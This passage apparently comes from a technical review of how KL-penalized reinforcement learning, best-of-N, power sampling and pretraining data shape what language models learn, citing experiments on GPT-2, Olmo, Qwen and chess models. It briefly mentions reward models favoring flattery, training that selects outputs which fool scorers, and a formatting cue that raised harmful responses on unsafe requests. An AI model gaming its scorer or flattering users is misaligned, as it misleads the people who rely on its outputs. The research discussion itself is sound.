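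Developers added the penalty to stop models from drifting into gibberish. The Bayesian reading gives another reason to include it, since without the penalty the objective would not be equivalent to approximating a posterior. This reading also separates the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to reach it. A model can turn out badly because the target was wrong or because training missed it, and the two problems need different fixes.

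The Bayesian account justifies less than its name might suggest. Exponentiating the reward is a choice, and Korbak and colleagues mention others, such as giving forbidden text a probability of zero. They acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β. It also doesn't explain the observation that average reward in RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

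The prior is open to question because a base model's probabilities reflect how often people write something, not how good it is. D is as correct as C, but it stays nine times rarer after the tilt only because it was nine times rarer in the base model. The mathematics doesn't correct unreliable evidence either, so if a reward model overrates flattery, the posterior will contain more flattery.

### Without a penalty

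If β is zero, the best distribution puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. When a single response has the top score, the optimal model writes only that response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that neither thorough exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it. Reward models give finely graded scores, so exact ties at the top are unlikely. With rewards of 0 and 1, all right answers tie, and every way of dividing the probability among them is optimal. A model that writes only C, one that writes only D and one that splits them evenly all have 100% accuracy.

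Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) tested this kind of reward on GPT-2 in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. In some experiments, a text received a reward of 1 if it contained a particular word and 0 otherwise. One of the nine words they tested was "Paris", which appeared in about one in 2,000 of GPT-2's own texts. The model trained with REINFORCE and no penalty learned to mention Paris as often as possible, even though repeating the word didn't increase the reward.

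An ordinary paragraph about Paris would have earned the full score without this repetition, but nothing in the objective favors it over the garbled one. REINFORCE also reinforces the extra mentions, not just the one that earned the reward, and a model that outputs "Paris" at every opportunity is unlikely to leave it out. The run for "Vampire" ended the same way, with one text that consisted almost entirely of that word appearing 1,576 times among the samples.

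The limiting tilt would instead be GPT-2's own writing with every text that lacks "Paris" removed, so it would be as fluent and varied as GPT-2 is when it mentions the city. Its KL divergence from GPT-2 would be log 2,000, or 7.6 nats. One could sample from it without training by generating texts from GPT-2 until one contained the word, which would take about 2,000 texts for each one kept.

Khalifa and colleagues developed a method for training a model toward that filtered distribution. In 17 experiments, with conditions defined by single words, word lists or classifiers, the model's outputs were more varied and closer to the target distribution than those of the reward-maximizing methods, but they satisfied the condition less often. The success rate was still rising after 30,000 steps and had not reached 100%.

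### Best-of-N as a distribution

Best-of-N draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. It involves no training, but the responses it returns still follow a distribution. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives that distribution for the case where no two responses have the same score.

Let F(y) be the chance that one draw scores no higher than response y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all N draws do, which has probability F(y)ᴺ. Removing the cases where the winner scores strictly lower leaves

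$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

This formula uses only the ranking of the responses, so doubling every score would not change best-of-N, though it would change the tilt at a fixed β. The formula also means that best-of-N can make a response at most N times as probable as it was. With N = 16, a text mentioning Paris would still come up less than 1% of the time, and it would take about 1,400 draws to get such a text half the time.

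In the four-answer example, best-of-16 returns a wrong answer only when all 16 draws are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. If it breaks ties in score at random, C gets 73% and D gets 8%, which keeps their ratio at 9 to 1. With rewards of 0 and 1 and random tie-breaking, best-of-N is an exponential tilt, because it multiplies the probabilities of all the right answers by one factor and those of all the wrong answers by another. Here it matches the tilt with β of about 0.27.

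The KL divergence has a simple formula when every response is very improbable and the scores are all different. A draw's rank can then be treated as a number u spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the winner's rank has density N uᴺ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(N uᴺ⁻¹) over winners. Since log u averages −1/N for winners, the result is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact. The true divergence in the four-answer example is 1.42 nats. With only two equally likely responses, one better than the other, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is most accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the N draws.

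The bound grows slowly, reaching 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the base model's responses, is much larger. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds it by N − 1 − log N, or 12.2 nats for N = 16. This divergence is larger because the base model often writes low-scoring responses that best-of-N almost never returns.

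Among distributions with the same KL divergence from the base model, the tilt has the highest average reward. If another had a higher average reward, it would also have a higher penalized reward, and the tilt would not be the optimum. Yet Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-N did better than penalized reinforcement learning at the same divergence. Those experiments measured how often people or a scorer preferred the output to the base model's, which isn't quite the same as average reward, but they still suggest that the trained models had not reached the tilt.

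### Conditioning versus maximizing

The Bayesian reading also suggests teaching the model what text with a given score looks like. Developers can prefix each text with its rating, train the model on the result as ordinary text, and later start the prompt with a high rating. The model then continues with the sort of text that tends to follow a high rating.

This approach should preserve variety. Conditioning on a high rating removes only the text that wouldn't get that rating, whereas maximization removes any variation that affects the score, even slightly. The added variety helps a user who wants several suggestions for a sentence, or who will recognize a good answer but can't specify it. Developers can also condition on a rating that is high but not extreme, which makes the model less likely to write the rare response that scores well by fooling the scorer.

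Conditioning on a high score and tilting toward high scores can produce very different distributions. Suppose 10% of a base model's responses score 8, 0.1% score 9, and the rest score 7 or below. Conditioning on a score of at least 8 gives the 8s 99% of the probability. A tilt with β = 0.1 multiplies the probability of the 9s relative to the 8s by e¹⁰, about 22,000, which gives the 9s more than 99%. The tilt is the better choice if the 9s really are better, but if the scorer rated them 9 by mistake, almost every response from the tilted model will be one of those mistakes.

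The contrast is weaker in other cases. With rewards of 0 and 1, the tilt approaches conditioning on correctness as β shrinks, so penalized maximization and conditioning have the same target. With graded scores, the target depends on the size of β relative to the gaps between scores. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress how easily a small β turns small gaps into large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which they give as an example of a weak penalty, a lead of 0.01 points multiplies a response's relative probability by 22,000.

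There are also practical objections to conditioning on ratings instead of using reinforcement learning. Learning what text looks like at every rating is harder than learning to write highly rated text, so the results are often worse. Conditioning on an extreme rating also still selects for text that fools the raters. Finally, both methods produce a network that gives probabilities for the next token, and that trained network is not the mathematical optimum of its objective. Developers who see bad samples during reinforcement learning can stop training before the model gets near that optimum.

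OpenAI's text-davinci-002 complicates the claim that imitation preserves variety. OpenAI fine-tuned it to imitate highly rated samples, yet its answers were so uniform that observers at first blamed RLHF. Heavy fine-tuning of any kind may reduce variety, or training on a model's own highly rated outputs may amount to a step of reinforcement learning, as it does in rejection fine-tuning. OpenAI published too little about the training to tell which explanation is right.

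Better evidence for conditioning comes from pretraining. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, tested several ways of using preference scores from the start of pretraining. One simple method, training the model to imitate text conditioned on that text's score, produced models that behaved better and were harder to provoke into bad outputs. But the thesis compared pretraining objectives with one another, so it doesn't show that conditioning would beat reinforcement learning applied to an already pretrained model.

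A more basic disagreement is whether variety is worth protecting at all. If one answer is best, a model that always gives it seems ideal. When a user wants ten different ideas, the reward could depend on how much each idea adds to the others, and the model wouldn't need to stay close to web text. On this view, the penalty is mainly a practical way to keep the model trying different outputs and to slow its drift into text unlike what the reward model was trained on.

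Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution is useful even for questions with one best answer, because it shows how uncertain the model is and lets the software sample many solutions and take the most common result. There is also a safety argument for staying close to the base model, since human scores may never be reliable enough to maximize. This argument is weaker where a program can check the answer.

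### From the target to a trained model

The tilt is the optimum over all possible distributions for a single prompt, taking every response's reward into account. Real training adjusts one network for all prompts at once and samples only a handful of responses to each. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) accepts the Bayesian derivation but points out that it doesn't specify how to optimize the objective. In the paper's sweep over training settings for a 7-billion-parameter model, 37% of RLHF runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward. Many of those settings were presumably poor, so well-tuned runs would fail less often, but the target was clearly not easy to reach even though it was well defined.

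Finite sampling is the most obvious obstacle. Suppose the base model gets a problem right once in a million tries. With β = 0.05, the tilted distribution would give a right answer 99.8% of the time, but only about one in 60,000 groups of 16 samples from the base model would contain one. The formula includes every response's reward, even if training never samples that response, so it can't show whether training will find the good ones.

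Even exact updates approach the tilt indirectly. The penalty has no effect on the first step, because the model hasn't moved yet, so that step widens the ratio of C to D as it would without a penalty. In the four-answer example with β = 0.5, about 25 steps of size 1 bring accuracy to 42%, close to its final 45%, but by then the ratio is roughly 24 to 1. D is so rare that its logit moves slowly, so the ratio takes more than a hundred further steps to return to nearly 9 to 1, and someone watching only accuracy would stop long before then.

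The objective also gives little incentive to recover D. As derived earlier, maximizing the penalized reward means minimizing KL(π ‖ π*), a divergence averaged over the trained model's own responses. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, contrasts this "reverse" divergence with the "forward" divergence of supervised fine-tuning, which is averaged over the data. If the model never produces D but otherwise matches the β = 0.5 tilt, the penalized reward falls only from 0.247 to 0.224, because the reverse divergence is just 0.046 nats, whereas the forward divergence would be infinite.

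This matters only when training stops short of the tilt, where both divergences are zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the penalized optimum gives some probability to every response the base model could write. This rules out a complete collapse at the optimum, but training may not reach it, and even there a response's probability can be far too low for it ever to appear.

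A run with a KL penalty can end far from its target. Alongside their own method, Khalifa and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty to train GPT-2 to write very positive text. In 10,000 samples, one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism appeared 4,418 times, and another text appeared 3,560 times. A tilt with a reward of 0 or 1 would have kept the relative frequencies of GPT-2's positive texts, and these two surely didn't make up 80% of them before training.

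Researchers disagree about whether the target or the training causes the loss of variety. Kruszewski and colleagues consider the filtered base model the right target and blame training with the reverse divergence, which leads models to settle on part of it. GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target, which concentrates on the top score when rewards are graded and keeps rare answers rare when rewards are equal. The four-answer example supports both views. The target never gives D more than a tenth of the probability on correct answers, and training stopped at 42% accuracy gives it much less. GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the target makes all good responses equally likely. Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the answer's frequency, which makes each answer's final probability proportional to its reward. In the example, either change would make the target an even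 split between C and D.

Developers have also changed how they use β. As Lambert recounts, the first RLHF work on language models, by Ziegler and colleagues, set a target KL divergence and had a controller adjust β by up to 2% per update to keep the model near it, so the tilt changed during training. Later recipes mostly used a small fixed β. More recently, GLM-5's training dropped the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot's Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 don't include one. When Lambert and colleagues trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out of the final recipe.

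Even a very weak penalty favors the base model's proportions among right answers, but without one, the outcome depends on the starting point, the samples and when training stops. Kruszewski and colleagues write that "no safeguard remains to preserve diversity" when the penalty is removed.

The success of these recipes also weakens one of Korbak and colleagues' arguments. They reasoned that the KL penalty must be what makes RLHF succeed, because reward maximization degenerates without it and methods that minimize a divergence work well without reinforcement learning. Their evidence supports this for learned rewards and simple word checks. But Lambert shows a run of about a million responses with no KL penalty (β = 0), starting from a pretrained 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, in which the verifiable reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated around a roughly stable level.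 A check on the final answer is harder to satisfy with gibberish than a check for the word "Paris", and a model that learns from its own samples tends to find solutions near where it started.

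## How much comes from pretraining?

Training can reward only responses the model writes, and the number of samples needed to find a given response is about one divided by its starting probability. That probability depends largely on the pretraining text. If the text contained thousands of proofs by induction and two that used some clever substitution, the model will write induction proofs readily and use the substitution almost never, even though a checker would give both full marks.

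Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities that a pretrained model assigns to different outputs, and the model may learn to combine two skills once it has each of them. But the starting probabilities determine which outputs the first updates can reward.

### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give this idea a formal definition. Let π be the distribution the training text came from and π̂ the model that pretraining produced. Their coverage profile at N is the chance that a response drawn from π is at least N times less probable under the model:

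$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

A lower coverage profile is better, despite the name. Suppose 90% of the solutions to a certain problem in the training data use induction and 10% use a counting argument, while the model gives these methods probabilities of 50% and 0.01%. The data-to-model ratios are 1.8 and 1,000. At N = 10 the coverage profile is 10%, because only the counting argument has a ratio above 10. At N = 2,000 it is zero, because neither ratio is that high. The KL divergence from the model to the data is the average logarithm of the same ratio, 1.22 nats here, but you can't tell from that number alone that the model almost never uses one of the two methods.

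Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N, with a number of samples proportional to N, falls short of a reference policy's success rate by about Cov_N. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. Pretraining tends to provide good coverage because its objective scores each text by log probability. When the model gives a training text only 1/N of the probability it has in the data, the score on that text drops by log N. A model that did this often would fit the data badly, so training would tend to produce a different one.

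Older arguments bound coverage by the KL divergence, which usually grows with the length of the response. If the divergence is 50 nats and we tolerate a 10% shortfall, they require about e⁵⁰⁰ samples. The new bound doesn't depend explicitly on length, which is consistent with sampling long solutions working in practice.

The theory also allows a model to have good coverage and still lack a rare strategy. Suppose one response in 10,000 uses a certain trick and the model trains on 1,000 responses. There is a 90% chance that the trick never appears in the training data, and a model that matched that data exactly would then give it a probability of zero. The KL divergence would be infinite, but the coverage profile would be only 0.01%, because so few responses use the trick. The omission would matter little on average, but the model would fail any problem that only the trick can solve.

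On a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and that coverage predicted pass@N better when N was large. To choose among checkpoints, they propose comparing every pair and counting the held-out texts to which the first checkpoint assigns at least N times the probability that the second does. They score each checkpoint by the highest count any other checkpoint gets against it, and pick the one with the lowest score. On the graph task, this method selected models with better pass@N than choosing the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence did.

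These results assume that the pretraining data contains good responses to the task. They also concern best-of-N, and Chen and colleagues leave open the minimum requirements for reinforcement learning.

### Both stages on a chessboard

To learn how pretraining affects the results of reinforcement learning, researchers have to run both many times, which takes too much compute with large language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, writing each move as four tokens. They then used supervised fine-tuning on puzzles to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing one. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on more puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if every move matched the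 known solution.

The researchers ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. The base model in each case was the fine-tuned model.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the moves in games it hasn't seen, turned out to be an excellent predictor of puzzle accuracy after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was −0.93 at 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations of reinforcement learning and −0.99 at 10²⁰. Loss predicted accuracy before reinforcement learning less well. Shen and colleagues summarize the relationship as

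$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\left(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where R is accuracy on a single try, L the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term says how good the model is at that reference amount, and g says how much accuracy each tenfold increase in compute adds. More pretraining tokens went with a larger g (correlation 0.84), and model size had a weaker effect. So additional pretraining helped twice, by raising the level and by making reinforcement learning more productive. The straight-line form holds only before accuracy starts to level off, and the researchers fitted it to puzzles of intermediate difficulty for that reason.

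With a small total budget, spending nearly everything on pretraining worked best, because starting reinforcement learning earlier didn't make up for a weaker model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Extrapolating with the fitted law, Shen and colleagues put the best share at about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one, each at the budget where that size becomes the best choice. They warn against reading such figures as predictions for language models, which have far larger vocabularies and need knowledge of the world.

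Accuracy over 16 tries, by contrast, rose quickly at first in the smallest of the four models, but in the larger ones it stayed almost flat under reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly. Using the same compute for more pretraining often raised it more.

To see why, the researchers compared the probability of each legal move in individual positions before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favored while the correct move stayed outside the top three. The second effect can cancel the first when the model has many tries.

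Shen and colleagues describe moves with a probability below 5% as "nearly absent", but a move at 4% appears at least once in about half of all groups of 16 samples, which is often enough for training to find and reward it. The result shows that reinforcement learning does more than strengthen the model's most likely moves, but it doesn't establish that training reached moves the model had no realistic chance of playing.

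After training, the models' written-out continuations also included more and better candidate moves, but they didn't extend further ahead, and the models still did poorly on lines of more than five moves.

To check this outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again did better afterward and improved faster. All 14 came from one run of one model, so loss and the number of tokens changed together, and this test can't separate their effects.

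The chess results seem to conflict with the graph experiment, where a better loss sometimes came with worse coverage, but the two compare different things. Shen and colleagues varied loss over a wide range by changing model size and data, and mostly measured success on a single try. Chen and colleagues compared checkpoints from the same training process and allowed many tries. Even in the chess models, loss predicted success on one try better than success over several. Loss appears to be a good guide to which of two very different models will train better, but a poor one for choosing between similar checkpoints when rare successes matter.

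### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning mainly concentrates probability on what the base model already favors, it should be possible to get a similar effect without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by drawing from what they call the power distribution:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')^\alpha}$$

With α = 4, their usual setting, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This is an exponential tilt in which the reward is the response's own log-probability and β is 1/(α − 1), or one third. The method uses no checker or reward model, so any improvement has to come from what the model learned in pretraining.

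The method depends on each correct solution being more probable than each wrong one. Suppose a model writes one correct solution with probability 10% and spreads the other 90% evenly over 90 different wrong ones. Raising each probability to the fourth power and renormalizing increases accuracy from 10% to 99%. In the earlier four-answer example, where the most likely answer is wrong, the same operation cuts accuracy from 10% to 0.05%.

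Lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token choice separately, whereas power sampling reweights complete responses. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also stresses this difference. Suppose a response can begin with X or Y. X leads to one complete response with probability 0.4, and Y leads to three with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low temperature compares 0.4² with 0.6² and picks Y 69% of the time. Power sampling compares 0.4² with three times 0.2² and picks X 57% of the time, favoring the less likely first step because it leads to a more probable complete response.

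Nobody can add up the powers of the probabilities over all possible texts, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. The software writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version according to a rule that favors the more probable text and corrects for how likely the rewrite was. After ten attempts, it adds the next block. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

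These are the percentages of problems that the pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one try:

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO, trained on MATH problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovers 87% of GRPO's gain, but low-temperature sampling alone recovers 67% with no extra tokens per sample. The size of the gain also depends on how one runs the base model. Zhu and colleagues found that the same model scored 63.2% on MATH problems before any training.

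Karan and Du's biggest win over reinforcement learning is less impressive than it looks, because the training run made the model worse. On HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 73.2% with power sampling and 13.4% after GRPO, but it had scored 21.3% before GRPO. The model had also already been fine-tuned, so it is weaker evidence about pretraining than the Qwen models.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation the method needs by choosing better places to rewrite. A second paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), rewrites from positions where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also focuses on these positions. Both fit the earlier finding that reinforcement learning changes next-token probabilities at only a small share of positions.

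Reinforcement learning can reach similar accuracy without producing the power distribution. Shen and colleagues tested for the power distribution in their chess models by looking for a single power that would turn the fine-tuned model's move probabilities into those of the model trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning sharpened the probabilities on average, but the fit was only moderate, and the best power varied a lot between positions. Sharpening preserves the ranking of moves, so it can't demote a probable wrong move as training with a checker can.

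### Two opening tokens

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that some pretrained models can match the accuracy of reinforcement learning, or come close, with much less compute. They wrote the first two tokens of the response and let the model continue. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the tokens were a period with a paragraph break, then "Okay". Single-try accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

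The search for this opening used no correct answers. It collected the 20 openings the model was most likely to write, sampled 16 continuations of each on 30 problems, and picked the opening whose final answers agreed most. This opening scored within 1.1 percentage points of the best of 500 openings tested later. Ten random openings scored between 27% and 47%, so interrupting the model's usual start isn't enough on its own.

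The comparison looks different on other tests:

| Test | Olmo-3-7B, no fixed opening | With the opening | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| AMC 23 (high-school competition) | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| HumanEval (code) | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |

On AIME, the hardest mathematics test in the table, the opening recovers only about half of the gain from reinforcement learning, so training there does more than start the model in the right style. The exam has few problems, but a 12-point gap measured over 32 responses per problem is hard to attribute to chance. The result also agrees with the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a fixed opening recovered only part of the gain.

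The opening also lengthened responses from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700. Length doesn't explain the improvement, because some other openings produced responses twice as long and scored below the unaided model. When Wang and colleagues cut all responses to the same length, the "Okay" responses still did better at cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more.

Reinforcement learning makes the same openings more likely. In Olmo-3-7B, the probability of starting with the paragraph break and "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65. In Qwen3-14B, the probability of starting with "Alright" and a comma rose from 0.04 to 0.58. Given the same preceding text, the base and trained models differed most at the first two tokens and much less afterward. When Wang and colleagues had the Olmo base model continue from openings the trained model had written, it matched the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500. If training can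 gain this much by making an existing habit more common, that may partly explain why even random rewards help some models.

What the model learns about openings can be specific to one prompt. After reinforcement learning, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with the prompt format used in training. With a different prompt, it scored 54.3%, and adding the opening raised its score to 92.4%. The model had the skill under both prompts, but training had taught it to readily use that skill only with the training format.

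### From "Okay" to "Chicken"

Olmo's developers finished pretraining with mid-training, a stage in which the model learns from selected and often synthetic text. In that text, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with "okay". To test whether this association gives the word its effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the mid-training data and retrained the model on it from an earlier checkpoint.

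With the unedited data, starting a response with "Chicken" gave 2.4% accuracy on MATH-500, and in one example the model made up a problem about chicken nuggets. With the edited data, "Chicken" gave 37.2%, about the same as "Okay" on the same model. These scores are lower than the earlier ones because the released model had ten times as much mid-training data. In ordinary sentences, the retrained model still used "chicken" for the bird or the food.

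"Okay" still produced the behavior after the edit, apparently because the model had learned part of the association before mid-training. But the probability of the model generating "Okay" after the paragraph break fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, so seeing it once would take about 2 million samples on average instead of about 7. A training loop starting from this model would almost never sample "Okay" and would have to reward some other opening, most likely "Chicken".

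The researchers also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. The model then responded to an opening "Okay" by writing a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. They could also transfer an instruction's effect to a different phrase. After they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, adding "Think duck duck goose" to the prompt gave 17% accuracy, up from 6%, while "Think step by step" gave 15%.

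An association like this can help or hurt reasoning, depending on where the word appears. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave about 70% accuracy on MATH-500, but inserting it at the start of the third to sixth gave 23% to 30%, below the 38% without it. The association also affects responses outside mathematics. On a set of unsafe requests, the base model gave a harmful response 0.2% of the time after the paragraph break and "Okay", and 42.4% of the time after an "Okay" with different spacing and punctuation.

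With the same prompt as Olmo, 94% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses contained no usable answer, and the best of the tested openings reached only 2% accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote out solutions without an opening, so the best openings added only two or three points. Wang and colleagues suggest that these differences come from the reasoning text each model saw in training. They cite earlier reports that Llama gained little from reinforcement learning but gained more after extra pretraining on mathematics.

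### What better data buys

Developers improve pretraining data by filtering out bad text, marking good text, or adding text that demonstrates a skill. These methods have different effects on what a later training loop can find.

Filtering the training data raises the average quality of what the model writes, but it can make a rare strategy either more or less common. Suppose that of 1,000 solutions in the data, 900 are wrong, 90 are right and use the standard method, and 10 are right and use an unusual one. A filter keeps 10% of the wrong solutions and 90% of the standard ones. If it also keeps 90% of the unusual ones, their share rises from 1% to 5%, and a model that matches the data produces one in every 20 samples on average instead of one in every 100. If the filter keeps only 10% of the unusual solutions, as it does with wrong ones, their share falls to 0.6%, or one in every 172 samples.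 The share of right solutions rises to about half in both cases, so we can't tell from average quality whether the unusual method became more or less common.

A toy experiment in *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) suggests that training on narrow data also leaves few parameter settings near the trained network's own that are useful for other tasks. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue simple curves, then added random noise to the networks' parameters. After training on many kinds of curve, the altered networks produced many kinds of continuation, some of them close to any given target. Training on straight lines alone worked best for straight lines, which the network predicted almost perfectly, but the altered versions all behaved much alike.

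Gan and Isola found something similar in language models. They randomly changed the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger the model, the more often a change improved its score on a task. Most of the changes that helped on some tasks hurt on others. They then selected the 50 best of a large number of altered models and combined their answers by vote. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO with equal training compute. The comparison favors voting, since the models trained with PPO and GRPO gave only one answer, and part of the gain came from better formatting. Still, random search would fail if pretraining hadn't already brought the weights close to useful solutions.

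Shen and colleagues compared narrow and broad data more directly in chess models, though during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Fine-tuning on the solution moves alone improved single-try accuracy at every model size, but the gain in accuracy over 16 tries shrank as models got larger. Fine-tuning on traces that explored several continuations before giving the solution produced better results over 16 tries, especially on hard puzzles. The researchers used those traces for all their reinforcement learning because the traces let larger models sample a wider range of correct solutions.

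Developers can label text instead of choosing whether to keep or discard it. CTRL, a 2019 language model, learned from text that began with a label such as "Wikipedia", so users could ask for a particular kind of text. When the label is a quality score, as in Korbak's pretraining experiments, the model still learns from low-scoring text, including any unusual strategies in it. The word "Okay" works much like an accidental label for careful reasoning, and Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could add such cues on purpose.

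Adding reasoning traces in mid-training can make a whole style of response more likely. In Olmo-3-7B, phrases that check earlier work appear in 97% of responses that open with "Okay" and in 5% of those that open with "To". The base model could already produce these checks before any reinforcement learning because its training data included many examples in synthetic text.

Olmo's pretraining included data that developers built to teach reasoning, which complicates comparisons between a base model and its trained version. When reinforcement learning on Olmo brings out long, self-checking solutions, they come from that part of pretraining. The same experiment on a model that had seen only ordinary web text could have a different result, as it did for Llama.

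## Do released models solve more problems after training?

If reinforcement learning mostly draws on abilities from pretraining, the base model should solve nearly every problem the trained model solves, given enough tries. Single-try accuracy can't test this, because it rises whether a model solves a problem more often or for the first time. Researchers therefore give both models many tries at each problem. If training adds the ability to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead however many tries they get. If it only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up, and if it also loses some solutions, the base model should end up ahead.

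### The base models overtake

Yue and colleagues started the dispute in April 2025 by running this comparison on released models. Most of their mathematics results come from SimpleRL-Zoo, a family of models trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems and rewarded only for correct answers. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, all of which had only been pretrained. Yue and colleagues gave the base and trained models the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled responses of up to 16,384 tokens at a temperature of 0.6.

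On all the mathematics tests, the trained models were ahead on one try, but the base models passed them after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Base models also overtook two trained models with strong AIME 2024 scores, even though training had raised the one-try score there by as much as 30 points. Programming and visual mathematics showed the same pattern, although those runs started from models that were already fine-tuned. The programming result matters because a program that passes every unit test is almost never a lucky guess.

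A right answer in mathematics can come from wrong reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of the 6 problems the researchers could judge, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they give no sign that the base model solved more problems by luck than the trained model did.

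Yue and colleagues then asked whether the trained model's solutions were ones the base model might have written. They used perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a response y with T tokens and a model π, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_\pi(y) = \pi(y \mid x)^{-1/T}$$

Low perplexity means that a model assigns the text high probability. On two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions fell in the lower part of the range for its own solutions. The researchers conclude that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model's distribution.

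The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. Suppose a thousand-token solution contains five tokens to which the base model gives a probability of 0.01 instead of nearly 1. The solution becomes ten billion times less likely, but its perplexity rises by only 2.3%. Reinforcement learning changes a small share of tokens, so average perplexity is a poor test of whether the base model would have produced the decisive ones. The perplexity result shows that the trained model writes in a style that is likely under the base model.

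Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved many more problems than its base model at every number of tries. The test can therefore detect added ability, at least when it comes from a strong teacher.

The choice of algorithm made little difference. A 7B model was trained with six reinforcement learning methods, and each left single-try accuracy about 43 points below the base model's accuracy over 256 tries. In one of these runs, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while accuracy over 256 tries fell. Training with 32 sampled answers per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still did better.

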